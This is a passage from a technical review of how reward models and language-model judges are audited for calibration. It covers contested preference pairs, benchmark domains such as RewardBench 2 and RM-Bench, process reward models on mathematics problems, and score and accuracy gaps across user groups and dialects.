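The test subsets were small, ranging from 69 to 298 pairs. With 70 contested pairs and 300 agreed ones, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so most of these scores, though not Nemotron's, are too close to 0.5 to show that margins are worse than guessing. The researchers also trained models that predict a spread of opinion alongside the score, and these reached 0.58 to 0.65. This suggests that the text of the prompt and responses contains clues to disagreement that ordinary margins don't capture.

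Selecting contested pairs by their votes also reduces the expected difference in confidence between contested and unanimous pairs. In the earlier example where 20% of pairs split 60/40 and the rest split 90/10, suppose four people vote on each pair. The average true support for the more popular response is about 79% on pairs where the four disagree and 88% on pairs where they are unanimous. A perfect reward model would be less than ten points less confident on the contested pairs.

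An average confidence of 0.80 on contested pairs therefore does not prove overconfidence. The lack of any difference in confidence between contested and agreed pairs is better evidence of a problem. If confidence varies by about 15 points from pair to pair, the difference between even the smallest and largest subsets would have a standard error of about two points, so a nine-point difference would have been easy to detect.

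The main results cover contested pairs as a group, so they don't show whether reward models are worse at predicting disagreement over ambiguous prompts, refusals or length. An auditor who needs a figure for political or moral questions would have to collect votes on them separately.

### Prompts with several correct answers

Padmakumar and colleagues grouped pairs of responses by whether the prompt had one correct answer or several, so they could call a case subjective without first seeing annotators disagree. They tested a DeBERTa-V3 reward model from the Open Assistant project, which was the most downloaded reward model on Hugging Face at the time. Their test set had 150 pairs, and three annotators estimated how many people in ten would prefer each response.

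| Prompts | Correlation with estimated support | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 0.80 | 16 points |
| Several correct answers | 0.57 | 26 points |
| One correct answer, new datasets | 0.69 | 20 points |
| Several correct answers, new datasets | 0.25 | 28 points |

"New datasets" means datasets that weren't used to train the reward model. The paper illustrates the problem by asking which season is best. When the two responses are "fall" and "summer", the reward model gives one a 0.85 probability of being preferred, although people would be divided. When they are "fall" and "autumn", which mean the same thing, it still gives one a probability of 0.68.

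The average errors are more informative than the correlations. Support for an answer tends to be near 0% or 100% when a question has one right answer, and such widely spread values make a high correlation easier to achieve. Support for answers to subjective questions is often closer to the middle, so errors of the same size would produce a lower correlation. A correlation also ignores whether the predictions are too extreme overall. The average error avoids both problems, and it was still ten points larger when there were several correct answers.

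The low correlation of 0.25 comes from only 34 pairs, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.5. The average error was 25 points on similar prompts from datasets used in training and 28 on the new ones, so the fall in correlation may overstate the effect of unfamiliar data. The paper lists 106 prompts with several correct answers, but its counts for familiar datasets (66) and new ones (34) add up to 100.

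The correlation also varied by dataset. It was 0.97 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data but 0.47 on a set of summaries, though the model had trained on both. With only 25 pairs from each dataset, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of having several correct answers from other differences between datasets. The results also depend on the annotators' guesses about other people, which the researchers didn't check against a larger poll.

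The average error was lower on pairs of near-paraphrases (18 points) than on pairs with distinguishable responses (24 points). This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that reward models are less confident when annotators see little difference between two responses.

### Accuracy by strength of preference

An older way to check reward models on close calls is to group pairs of responses by how strongly annotators preferred one over the other. Meta reported reward-model accuracy this way in 2023 for Llama 2, its family of language models. As Padmakumar and colleagues describe, Llama 2's developers also used the strength ratings in training, so that the reward model would score two responses further apart when one was significantly better than when it was only slightly better.

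Lower accuracy on slight preferences may only reflect divided opinion, as it may on any contested part of the data, so an auditor also needs the model's average confidence in each group to judge calibration.

Even then, the comparison can mislead if the same person supplies both the choice and the strength rating. Suppose 90 of 100 people choose response A, 70 of them significantly, and all ten who choose B prefer it only slightly. Among the 30 people with slight preferences, 20 choose A, or 67%. A model that correctly predicts 0.90 would look overconfident by 23 points in this group and underconfident by 10 points among the 70 people with significant preferences, who all choose A. As with contested pairs, the auditor should sort the pairs using some people's answers and test the model on other people's.

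### Newer reward models trained on divided votes

A 2026 experiment by Fang and colleagues supports the earlier finding about majority labels. They trained Bradley–Terry models on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who preferred each response, and compared them with models trained on the majority's choice. All models in the table below started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. RewardBench mostly tests pairs in which one response is clearly better, while the PPE pairs have real users' votes from Chatbot Arena. Lower Brier scores are better.

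| Training data | Labels | RewardBench Brier score | PPE Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Vote shares | 0.209 | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Majority winner | 0.194 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Vote shares | 0.169 | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority winner | 0.178 | 0.285 |

A model that gave every response a 0.50 chance of winning would have a Brier score of 0.250. On ordinary users' votes, three of these four models were so overconfident that they scored worse than that, even though all four picked the user's choice more often than chance.

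With MultiPref, majority labels improved the score on clear pairs but made the score on users' votes much worse. A developer who checked only RewardBench would have chosen the model that was less reliable on typical requests. With HelpSteer3, vote shares gave better scores on both benchmarks, but the model was still overconfident on users' votes, perhaps partly because HelpSteer3's filter removes many of the most divided pairs.

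These results don't show how the models performed on contested pairs, because PPE has only one vote per pair and the averages cover many kinds of prompt. The models are also small by current standards. Dividing all the margins by a fitted temperature might remove much of the overconfidence, but it wouldn't help a model distinguish disagreement from agreement.

### Language models used as judges

Developers often ask a general-purpose language model to compare two responses, either to evaluate another model or to create training labels. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge with the instructions from Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, which allow it to declare a tie. The table shows how often it named a winner:

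| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly contested | 76.0% | 65.0% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |

Like the reward models, the judge recognised some ties but named a winner at least as often on strongly contested pairs as on agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it was somewhat more cautious on contested pairs overall.

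The researchers argue that an ideal judge would call contested pairs ties, but whether it should depends on the judge's purpose. A judge meant to predict which response most people would choose can reasonably name a winner when people split 60/40. But if a benchmark's judge consistently favours one side of a dispute, the benchmark will penalise developers who reasonably chose the other.

On contested MultiPref pairs where one response complied and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both refused, it favoured responses that suggested professional help or offered another solution. It also favoured refusals that criticised the user's request or values, which won 65% of the time and lost 25%. Refusals that clearly stated the model couldn't comply lost 71% of the time.

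Responses that asked for clarification also scored poorly. On a set of underspecified prompts, the judge gave them an average of 6.94 out of 10, compared with 8.48 for responses that answered several possible readings. The responses came from three language models, and the judge scored each response separately, so other differences between them may have contributed to the gap.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the same problems in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They ranked its prompts with one of their models for predicting disagreement and read the 50 rated most divisive. In 21 of these, some language models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. Eight of the 50 were underspecified. In six of those eight, at least one language model had asked for clarification, and the clarifying response lost in five. Six cases are too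 few for a reliable rate, but the format builds in this kind of bias because the benchmark stops after one reply, so a useful question gets no credit for the better answer it would have led to.

Later judges have also rarely declared ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons ties. It picked the opposite winner from the human voter 1,102 times, compared with 817 for an automatic method that scores responses by the essential facts they contain. It also agreed with the voter on the winner more often, 2,298 times against 1,862. When both the voter and the automatic evaluator named a winner, GPT-4.1 picked the opposite one 32% of the time and the fact-based method 30%. Most of GPT-4.1's extra reversals therefore came from naming a winner more often. Each comparison had only one human vote, so a reversal could also mean that the voter held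 a minority view.

Li and colleagues found that judges asked for a probability instead of a winner still gave answers far from the actual vote shares, even when the judges reasoned step by step or the researchers combined several of their answers. Fine-tuning on vote shares reduced the errors considerably, but one of the better versions still had a mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 28 percentage points. The votes were simulated, so it is unclear how well these figures apply to human disagreement.

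### Disagreement between judges

If a judge always names a winner on contested pairs, the winner may depend on which judge a developer uses. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models as judges on 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. On 23% of the pairs, at least a third of the judges that named a winner chose the less popular response. Two judges agreed on the winner about half the time on these pairs, compared with 74% across the whole collection. Some of that drop is inevitable because the researchers selected these pairs for disagreement.

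They also asked the judges to compare each pair on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. Excluding two judges that were strongly influenced by the order of the responses, judges that chose different winners still agreed 86% of the time on which response had more of a given quality. For one pair of home workout plans, 8 judges chose one plan and 11 chose the other. But all 19 rated the same plan more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently rated the other more insightful. The judges seem to have differed mainly in how much weight they gave each quality.

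Judges that chose different winners agreed 91.5% of the time about which response was more harmful, but only 64% of the time about which was more factually accurate and 66% about which had the more correct final answer. Some of the disputed pairs are therefore hard to judge rather than matters of opinion, and at least one judge is wrong about them. Cao and colleagues accept that disagreement alone doesn't show that a question is subjective.

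The main part of the study uses language models, not people, to identify contested pairs. In a small follow-up, seven people judged 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed. On average, two people chose the same winner 57.6% of the time. A five-to-two split would produce 52% agreement and a six-to-one split 71%, so people were often divided on these pairs too. The researchers picked the pairs by hand, so the result doesn't show how often disagreement among models predicts disagreement among people. An auditor could still use several models to find candidates cheaply, then collect human votes to check which pairs are contested.

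## What audits find across task types and response categories

A reward model's accuracy can differ by 40 percentage points or more between kinds of task. Published audits rarely report calibration for each kind, so an auditor has to combine overall calibration figures with accuracy by category. Nearly all of this work uses correctness as the target, not the share of people who prefer a response.

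### Accuracy in RewardBench 2's six domains

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In every domain except Ties, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, and a model has to score the right one highest. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives results from the benchmark's 2025 paper, in which Malik and colleagues list 21 leading models. The top reward model is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general-purpose language model acting as a judge.

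| Domain | Prompts | What the right response does | Top reward model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Range of all 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 | 67.4–87.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 61.9 | 35.0–66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the correct answer | 77.6 | 89.8 | 61.7–89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that a model should decline | 96.7 | 88.1 | 88.1–96.9 |
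| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that the user asked | 98.4 | 80.5 | 80.5–98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Is one of several right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 | 67.2–90.6 |

Newer models may score higher. The ranking of the domains also varies between models, since Gemini had the best Math score in the list and the worst Focus score.

As explained earlier, low accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model is overconfident.

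The Ties domain comes closest to testing confidence directly. A model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones. For example, a model asked to judge colours of the rainbow might give red 5, green 3.5, violet 3 and brown 2. It passes the accuracy part because brown, the wrong answer, comes last. It fails the other part because the spread among the right answers is 2, while the gap between violet and brown is only 1. Converted to probabilities, these scores give red an 88% chance of beating violet, but violet only a 73% chance of beating brown.

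The Ties test compares gaps with each other, so multiplying every score by ten wouldn't change the result. A model could pass while giving red a 0.99 chance of beating green, provided it gave both an even higher chance of beating brown. A good Ties score is evidence that the margins are in sensible proportion to each other, but not that the probabilities are calibrated.

### Top-choice calibration and what it correlates with

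Anthropic's 2022 calibration curves, described earlier, were an early hint that calibration depends on the task, but they came from different models and test sets.

Thies and colleagues made a broader comparison by measuring the calibration of the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two responses. The probability that a response is the best of four is

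P(response i is best) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4)).

If four responses score 2.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 0, the highest-scoring one has a predicted probability of 0.67 of being right. The researchers pooled the predictions for all four responses to each prompt, sorted them into ten equal-width bins, and compared the average prediction in each bin with the share of its responses that were right. They left out the Ties domain because its prompts have more than one right answer.

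The formula in the paper's appendix omits the exponentials and divides each raw score by the sum of the four. Adding the same constant to every score should not change the result, but this version would give the favourite 0.60 here and only 0.28 if every score were ten points higher. The printed formula may be shorthand, since the paper notes elsewhere that models often output the logarithm of the quantity the method needs. It would be worth checking the code before reusing the method.

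Pooling all four responses also makes the calibration error look smaller than the error on the favourites alone. Suppose a model always gives its favourite a probability of 0.94 and each of the other three 0.02, but the favourite is correct 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The gap is 24 points for the favourites and 8 points for the others. Since the favourites are a quarter of the predictions, the pooled ECE is 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.12, or 12 points, which is half the gap for the favourites.

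Models with a lower ECE tended to have higher accuracy. The ranking of models by ECE agreed most with their accuracy rankings in Focus and Safety, and least with those in Math and precise instruction following. It agreed more closely with the overall leaderboard score than with accuracy in any single domain.

Each model has a single ECE for all five domains together, while accuracy is reported separately for each domain, so these results don't show that reward models are better calibrated on Focus than on Math. If ranking the models from lowest to highest overall ECE gave the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest Focus accuracy, the correlation would be perfect even if every model were badly overconfident on Focus.

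Thies and colleagues suggest one possible explanation: responses in Focus and Safety can be more or less correct, so a model's confidence can follow their quality, whereas one small slip makes a mathematical answer or a constrained response entirely wrong. Another possible explanation is that the domains differ in size. Focus, Factuality and Safety supply 80% of the prompts in the pooled ECE, while Math and instruction following supply 20%, so doing badly on Focus is likely to worsen a model's overall ECE much more than doing equally badly on Math. Accuracy on 160 prompts also has a standard error of about four points, and this noise weakens any correlation. Computing the ECE separately for each domain, with the simulated baseline described earlier, would help to distinguish these explanations.

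Part of the link between accuracy and calibration may arise automatically when models are equally confident. If three models are all 95% confident on average but are right 85%, 75% and 65% of the time, their confidence exceeds their accuracy by 10, 20 and 30 points, so the most accurate model is also the best calibrated.

### When the wrong response has the better style

RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs right and wrong responses, has three difficulty levels, but the hard level doesn't contain harder questions. The levels differ in presentation. In easy pairs the right response has the more elaborate style, in normal pairs the styles match, and in hard pairs the wrong response has the more elaborate one. Peng and colleagues report these accuracies:

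| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| WildReward-8B | 83.5 | 78.4 | 69.7 |

Accuracy below 50% is one of the few accuracy results that prove miscalibration on their own, because a reward model always assigns the response it scores higher at least a 0.50 chance of being better. The Skywork model was right on only 42.1% of the hard pairs, so it was overconfident by at least 7.9 points on them, and probably by much more. Yet it scored 94.3% on the original RewardBench, and a developer who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect that the model could so often score a polished wrong answer above a better one.

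Which language model wrote a response has a smaller effect. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank responses from the language model they were built on, or from its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. The pattern persisted when the researchers separated reward models by training data. An auditor can check for this bias by comparing pairs in which one response comes from the reward model's own family with pairs in which neither does. The bias matters less when a single policy writes all the responses, because it raises all their scores by a similar amount.

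### What a low average error can hide

WildReward, which Peng and colleagues trained on user feedback from chat logs, has the ECE of 2.76% mentioned earlier, one of the best calibration results in this literature. Its margins help predict its accuracy. When the researchers kept only the pairs with a margin above 0.2, about half of the set, accuracy rose to 87%, which implies roughly 70% on the rest.

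But the 2.76% describes margins on one dataset, the normal level of RM-Bench, after the rescaling mentioned earlier. Fitting that rescaling to half of the pairs makes the average confidence match the accuracy on those pairs. If the other half is similar, as a random half would be, the rescaling also removes any general overconfidence there before the measurement. The result therefore shows that accuracy rose with margin in about the right proportion, not that the raw scores were calibrated.

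The average also covers categories with very different accuracies. The smaller of the two WildReward models had these results on the same normal-level pairs:

| Category | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Refusing sensitive requests | 90.4% |
| Chat | 79.3% |
| Math | 75.6% |
| Answering harmless requests in the safety set | 72.0% |
| Code | 65.8% |

If the model's average confidence were about 77% in every category, close to its overall accuracy, it would be underconfident by 13 points on refusals and overconfident by 11 points on code. These errors could cancel in the overall ECE, as in the first section's hypothetical audit. The true errors may be much smaller, because the model may well be less confident about code.

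A correction that works on the normal pairs might not work on the hard ones. The larger WildReward model's accuracy falls by 9 points from normal to hard, and ArmoRM's falls by 16. If their confidence stayed the same, their overconfidence would grow by the same amounts.

The two safety categories show that a small part of the training data can greatly change accuracy within a category. Users often reacted badly when a chatbot refused a sensitive request, even if the refusal was justified. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels based on these reactions, about 0.3% of the training set. Without these corrections, the model in effect learned to favour compliance. Its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on sensitive requests and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless ones. Averaging the two categories would have shown only an 18-point drop, hiding most of the change.

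### Reward models that score reasoning steps

A process reward model scores a partial solution after each step of reasoning. Developers often interpret its score as the probability that the solution will end in the right answer. This makes its calibration easier to check than an ordinary reward model's, because researchers can have a language model finish the same partial solution many times and count the correct answers.

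Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) did this in *Know What You Don't Know* with six language models, called solvers here, on two sets of mathematics problems. One set is MATH500, which resembles the process reward model's training data, and the other has much harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which they chose for its strong benchmark results. "Solved" is the solver's success rate with a single attempt.

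| Solver | MATH500 solved | MATH500 ECE | AIME solved | AIME ECE | AIME error, bins weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.24 | 3% | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.13 | 8% | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.16 | 9% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11 | 14% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.10 | 9% | 0.35 | 0.39 |

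Most of the error was overestimation. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, predictions that were too high accounted for 97% of the average squared error. The ECE was higher on AIME than on MATH500 for every solver except the weakest.

Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worse for weaker solvers. This holds on MATH500, where the two Llama models had the largest errors, but on AIME it depends on the measure. The ECE on AIME was largest for R1-Qwen-7B, the strongest solver on those problems, while the version of ECE that weights all bins equally was largest for the weakest solver.

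For example, suppose a solver always fails, and the reward model gives 90% of its partial solutions a score of 0.05 and the other 10% a score of 0.90. The ECE is only 0.135, because most of the scores are nearly right. Weighting the two bins equally gives 0.475. A weak solver's work may often look hopeless, so low scores are accurate, but its few promising attempts also fail. A stronger solver may write many more partial solutions that look convincing but fail.

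Some of this error is unavoidable because the reward model's input doesn't identify which solver will continue the work. If one solver would complete a half-finished proof 80% of the time and another 30%, no single score can be right for both. An auditor should therefore measure calibration with the solver developers intend to use.

The errors matter when developers use the score to decide how many attempts to generate. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, two attempts give a 99% chance that at least one is right. If the chance is really 10%, it takes 44. When Park and colleagues used uncorrected scores to set the number of attempts this way, Llama-3.2-1B made about one attempt per MATH500 problem and got 23% right, compared with 48% when it made a fixed 64 attempts.

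They then retrained the reward model's output layer on success rates measured on 500 other mathematics problems, and used a cautious estimate of the success rate to set the number of attempts. The same solver got 46% right with about 64% of the fixed budget. On AIME, retraining reduced the ECE to below 0.10 for all six solvers, but the equally weighted error was still between 0.13 and 0.40. When nearly every attempt fails, a model can achieve a low ECE by giving nearly every attempt a low score.

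### Writing, law, research reports and other languages

High scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence that a reward model can judge creative writing. RewardBench 2's Focus domain includes requests for writing, but its wrong responses were generated from altered versions of the prompt, so they miss what the user asked for. A model can score 98% by detecting stories about the wrong subject, even if it can't predict which of two stories on the right subject people would prefer.

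RewardBench 2 has no separate domain for legal advice or long research reports. Its Factuality results are the closest substitute, but they come from ordinary chat prompts. A research report can contain hundreds of claims, and one report may be better than another in some places and worse in others. To test reward models for these uses, an auditor would need responses of realistic length and judges with relevant expertise.

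For other languages, Malik and colleagues point to M-RewardBench, which translates the original RewardBench prompts into many languages. Because the prompts are the same, a drop in accuracy in one language is unlikely to come from harder questions, though poor translation could still cause it. However, a translated question about American schools, for instance, isn't what a user in another country would normally ask. WildReward's training data covers only English and Chinese, so its calibration in other languages needs a separate test.

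### Real differences and effects of benchmark design

Some tasks look harder than they are because the reward model has more responses to choose from. In RewardBench 2, it has to score the right response above three wrong ones. If it did so 75% of the time for each wrong response, and the comparisons were independent, it would score the right response above all three 42% of the time. An accuracy of 42% on instruction following may therefore reflect about the same ability as 75% in a benchmark of pairs, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

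Scores also depend on how the wrong responses were made. For the Factuality domain, Malik and colleagues used some errors that language models made naturally and others that they told the models to insert. Reward models found the natural errors harder to detect, so a different mixture would have changed the Factuality score for the same reward models.

The high Safety scores have a similar limitation because each prompt in that domain has one response that declines and three that comply, so a model that always preferred refusals would get full marks. The WildReward results on sensitive and harmless requests show why a benchmark needs both kinds of request. The designers also left out subjective and underspecified requests because people disagree about how a model should respond to them. That makes the labels more reliable but removes the prompts on which overconfidence is most likely.

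Even the ranking of models can change with the benchmark. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* collects results in which Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores higher than DeepSeek-BTRM-27B on the original RewardBench (93.8% to 81.7%) but lower on the human votes in PPE (56.6% to 68.3%). The paper also gives an average that excludes RewardBench, because test material from it is known to have ended up in training data.

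Experiments that change one thing at a time provide stronger evidence. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on two different preference datasets:

| Training data | Factuality | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 75.4 | 86.7 | 76.2 |
| Skywork | 62.5 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Both | 74.3 | 89.6 | 90.7 |

Skywork data was 16 points better for Focus and 13 points worse for Factuality. Benchmark design can't explain these differences because the test prompts are the same in every row. The figures come from the best training run for each dataset, which may exaggerate small differences, but the same pattern appeared with other starting models. For Math, the starting model mattered more. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6%, slightly higher than one built on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

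The effect of style is similarly well supported, because RM-Bench varies the presentation and every model in the table above did worse when the wrong response had the more elaborate style. There is also good evidence that the process reward model overestimates success on AIME problems, where researchers compared its scores with the actual success rates of six solvers. The two years of AIME contain only 60 problems, so the exact size of the errors is uncertain, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that ordinary reward models are worse calibrated on mathematics or instruction following than on Focus or Safety is much weaker, because it rests on accuracy and on correlations with a pooled ECE.

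## What audits find across groups of users

Audits that compare groups of users are harder to interpret than those that compare tasks, because researchers use the word "bias" for three different quantities. A score gap is a difference in the average score that a reward model gives to texts associated with each group. An accuracy gap is a difference in how often the model correctly predicts each group's choices. A calibration gap is a difference in how far the model's confidence in its predictions is above or below the rate at which each group's members agree with them.

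### One gap without the others

Suppose groups X and Y each judge responses to their own prompts. Three hypothetical reward models could each have only one kind of gap:

| Type of gap | Average score (X, Y) | Accuracy (X, Y) | Mean confidence (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 5.0, 2.0 | 75%, 75% | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Accuracy only | 3.0, 3.0 | 85%, 65% | 0.85, 0.65 |
| Calibration only | 3.0, 3.0 | 75%, 75% | 0.75, 0.90 |

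The model with only a score gap may have a higher baseline for X's prompts, which doesn't change any margin. The model with only an accuracy gap predicts Y's choices less well, perhaps because Y's members disagree more among themselves, but its confidence is lower to match. The model with only a calibration gap is overconfident by 15 points for Y, which can't be detected from the scores or accuracies.

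When two groups vote on the same pairs, the calibration gap between them equals the accuracy gap. A standard reward model gets no information about who is judging, so its confidence on those pairs is the same for both groups. If its mean confidence is 0.75, and 80% of group X's votes but only 60% of group Y's agree with it, the model is underconfident by 5 points for X and overconfident by 15 for Y. The calibration gap and the accuracy gap are both 20 points. Few published studies collect votes this way, and several contain no votes from the groups they discuss.

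### Opinions on controversial questions

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with 60 groups of Americans. The test used 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys on subjects such as politics, science and personal relationships. Each question served as a prompt and each answer option as a response. Elle turned the models' scores into probabilities with the extension of the Bradley–Terry formula described in the previous section, then measured how closely they matched the share of each group that chose each option, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

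Elle's measure is closer to calibration than to a score or accuracy gap, because it compares probabilities with shares of people. But the survey respondents stated their own opinions rather than choosing between a chatbot's answers. Someone who opposes a policy may still prefer a chatbot that doesn't take sides.

How well a reward model matched a group depended more on the model than on the group. Against all the participants in PRISM, which Elle used as a second dataset, the best model scored 0.930 and the worst 0.732. The order of the groups varied less between models. On the Pew questions, the rank correlation between models averaged 0.67. It was higher for groups defined by income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), and much lower for those defined by ethnicity (0.30) and US citizenship (0.05). The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education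 best, and matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well.

Elle concludes that reward models consistently favour some groups' opinions. The scale of the scores could also produce part of this pattern, because Elle used raw scores without fitting a temperature. Suppose a reward model scores three ordered options so closely that each gets a probability of one-third. A group that splits 40/30/30 would have a match of 0.95, and one that splits 80/10/10 a match of 0.65, although the model favours neither group's view. Several models with nearly equal scores would all rank the groups this way, so groups with strong shared opinions would always come near the bottom. Fitting a temperature to each model first would show how much of the pattern remains.

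Another of Elle's tests gives some reason to suspect that the scores contain little information about opinions. In StereoSet, a dataset of short sentences, each context comes with a stereotyped continuation, an anti-stereotyped one and an irrelevant one. Three of the seven reward models chose each continuation about equally often, including the irrelevant one. Another model, UltraRM, preferred the stereotyped continuation for every demographic category.

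Elle also used BBQ, a set of questions that test for stereotypes. One describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. Without further evidence, the right answer is "unknown". Two of the seven models tended to choose the stereotyped answer, while two others tended to choose "unknown". All seven did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups. These results concern the people described in a text, so they don't show how well a reward model predicts what disabled users prefer.

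Elle then tried to steer the models by adding a description of a person, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or a survey question with the person's answer. These additions changed the match only slightly (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched the target groups better without them. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that naming a group in the prompt makes a reward model predict that group's preferences. But Elle collected most of the data between July and September 2024, and newer reward models may use such information better.

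### Texts in African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and score gaps. They compared African American Language (AAL), a variety of English associated with Black people in the United States and Canada, with White Mainstream English (WME), their term for what is often called standard American English. They took 1,843 non-code examples from the original RewardBench and translated the prompts and responses into AAL with two rule-based programs. One program changes the grammar, and the other changes spellings to reflect pronunciation.

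All 17 reward models tested were less accurate on the AAL versions. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and 12 of the 17 drops were statistically significant. For example, one model correctly scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored a response that supplied a PIN higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The paper doesn't report the models' confidence, so the size of the accompanying calibration gap is unknown. One model's accuracy fell from 82% to 75%. If its confidence stayed the same, its overconfidence grew by 7 points, but if its confidence also fell by 7 points, its calibration didn't change.

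Mire and colleagues assume that the better response remains better after translation. This is reasonable when one response leaks private information and the other refuses. But the labels aren't AAL speakers' votes, so the test shows whether a reward model scores the same response higher in another dialect, not whether it predicts those speakers' preferences.

The score gaps are less consistent. On the machine-translated texts, every model scored WME responses higher on average than AAL responses, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets in AAL with WME translations, six models gave the WME versions significantly higher scores, nine gave the AAL versions higher scores, and two showed no significant difference.

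Awkward translation may explain some of this discrepancy. In an earlier validation of the pronunciation rules, AAL speakers rated the translations 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so a reward model might penalise odd spellings as well as dialect. The human-written texts are also an imperfect test, because they are isolated tweets without prompts, which reward models don't normally score. The accuracy drop is better evidence of a problem than the score gap, though awkward wording could contribute to the drop too.

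The researchers also kept the prompt in AAL and changed only the dialect of the reply. All 17 models scored replies in WME higher. Both replies answer the same prompt, so this score gap is a margin and could affect training. Whether it is an error depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. They stress that AAL speakers' preferences vary, so an auditor would need votes from AAL speakers on replies in both dialects.

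### Score gaps between different prompts

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, used different prompts for each group because different people ask different questions. Their groups were eight academic disciplines, including physics, economics and computer science, with 2,000 arXiv papers collected for each. They asked eight reward models to score each paper's real abstract as a response to a prompt that gave the title and requested an abstract. They argue that a fair reward model should give every discipline the same average score, since experts wrote all the abstracts.

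The average scores differed statistically significantly for 23 to 26 of the 28 pairs of disciplines, depending on the model. But with 2,000 papers per discipline, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation is enough to be significant.

To compare models, Song and colleagues divided each model's largest gap between disciplines by its average score. The results ranged from 9.8% to 262.9%, with one negative value of −111.5%. This calculation is unreliable because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. If two disciplines average 1 and 2, the normalised gap is 67%. Adding 10 to every score reduces it to 9%, even though the differences between scores stay the same.

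The share of variation in scores that lies between disciplines avoids this problem, because adding a constant doesn't affect it. The paper's F-statistics, which compare variation between and within disciplines, imply these shares:

| Reward model | Normalised largest gap | Share of variation between disciplines |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 9.8% | 3% |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 12.5% | 16% |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 39.5% | 6% |
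| GRM-llama3-8B | 82.1% | 6% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 87.5% | 18% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 110.6% | 11% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | −111.5% | 9% |
| Tulu-v2.5-13b | 262.9% | 14% |

Song and colleagues conclude that the best reward models are also the fairest, because the top two on RewardBench, Nemotron and ArmoRM, have the smallest normalised gaps. Nemotron's normalised gap is about a twentieth of Tulu's, but its share of variation is larger, so the conclusion depends on the arbitrary zero point.

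The study shows that average scores vary by subject, but neither measure shows that economists get a worse service than physicists. As the first section explained, raw Bradley–Terry scores for different prompts aren't comparable. Abstracts in different fields also vary in length, notation and style, and a discipline is a weak substitute for a demographic group. An auditor would need at least two responses to each prompt, and a judgement of which is better, to find out whether accuracy or calibration also varies.

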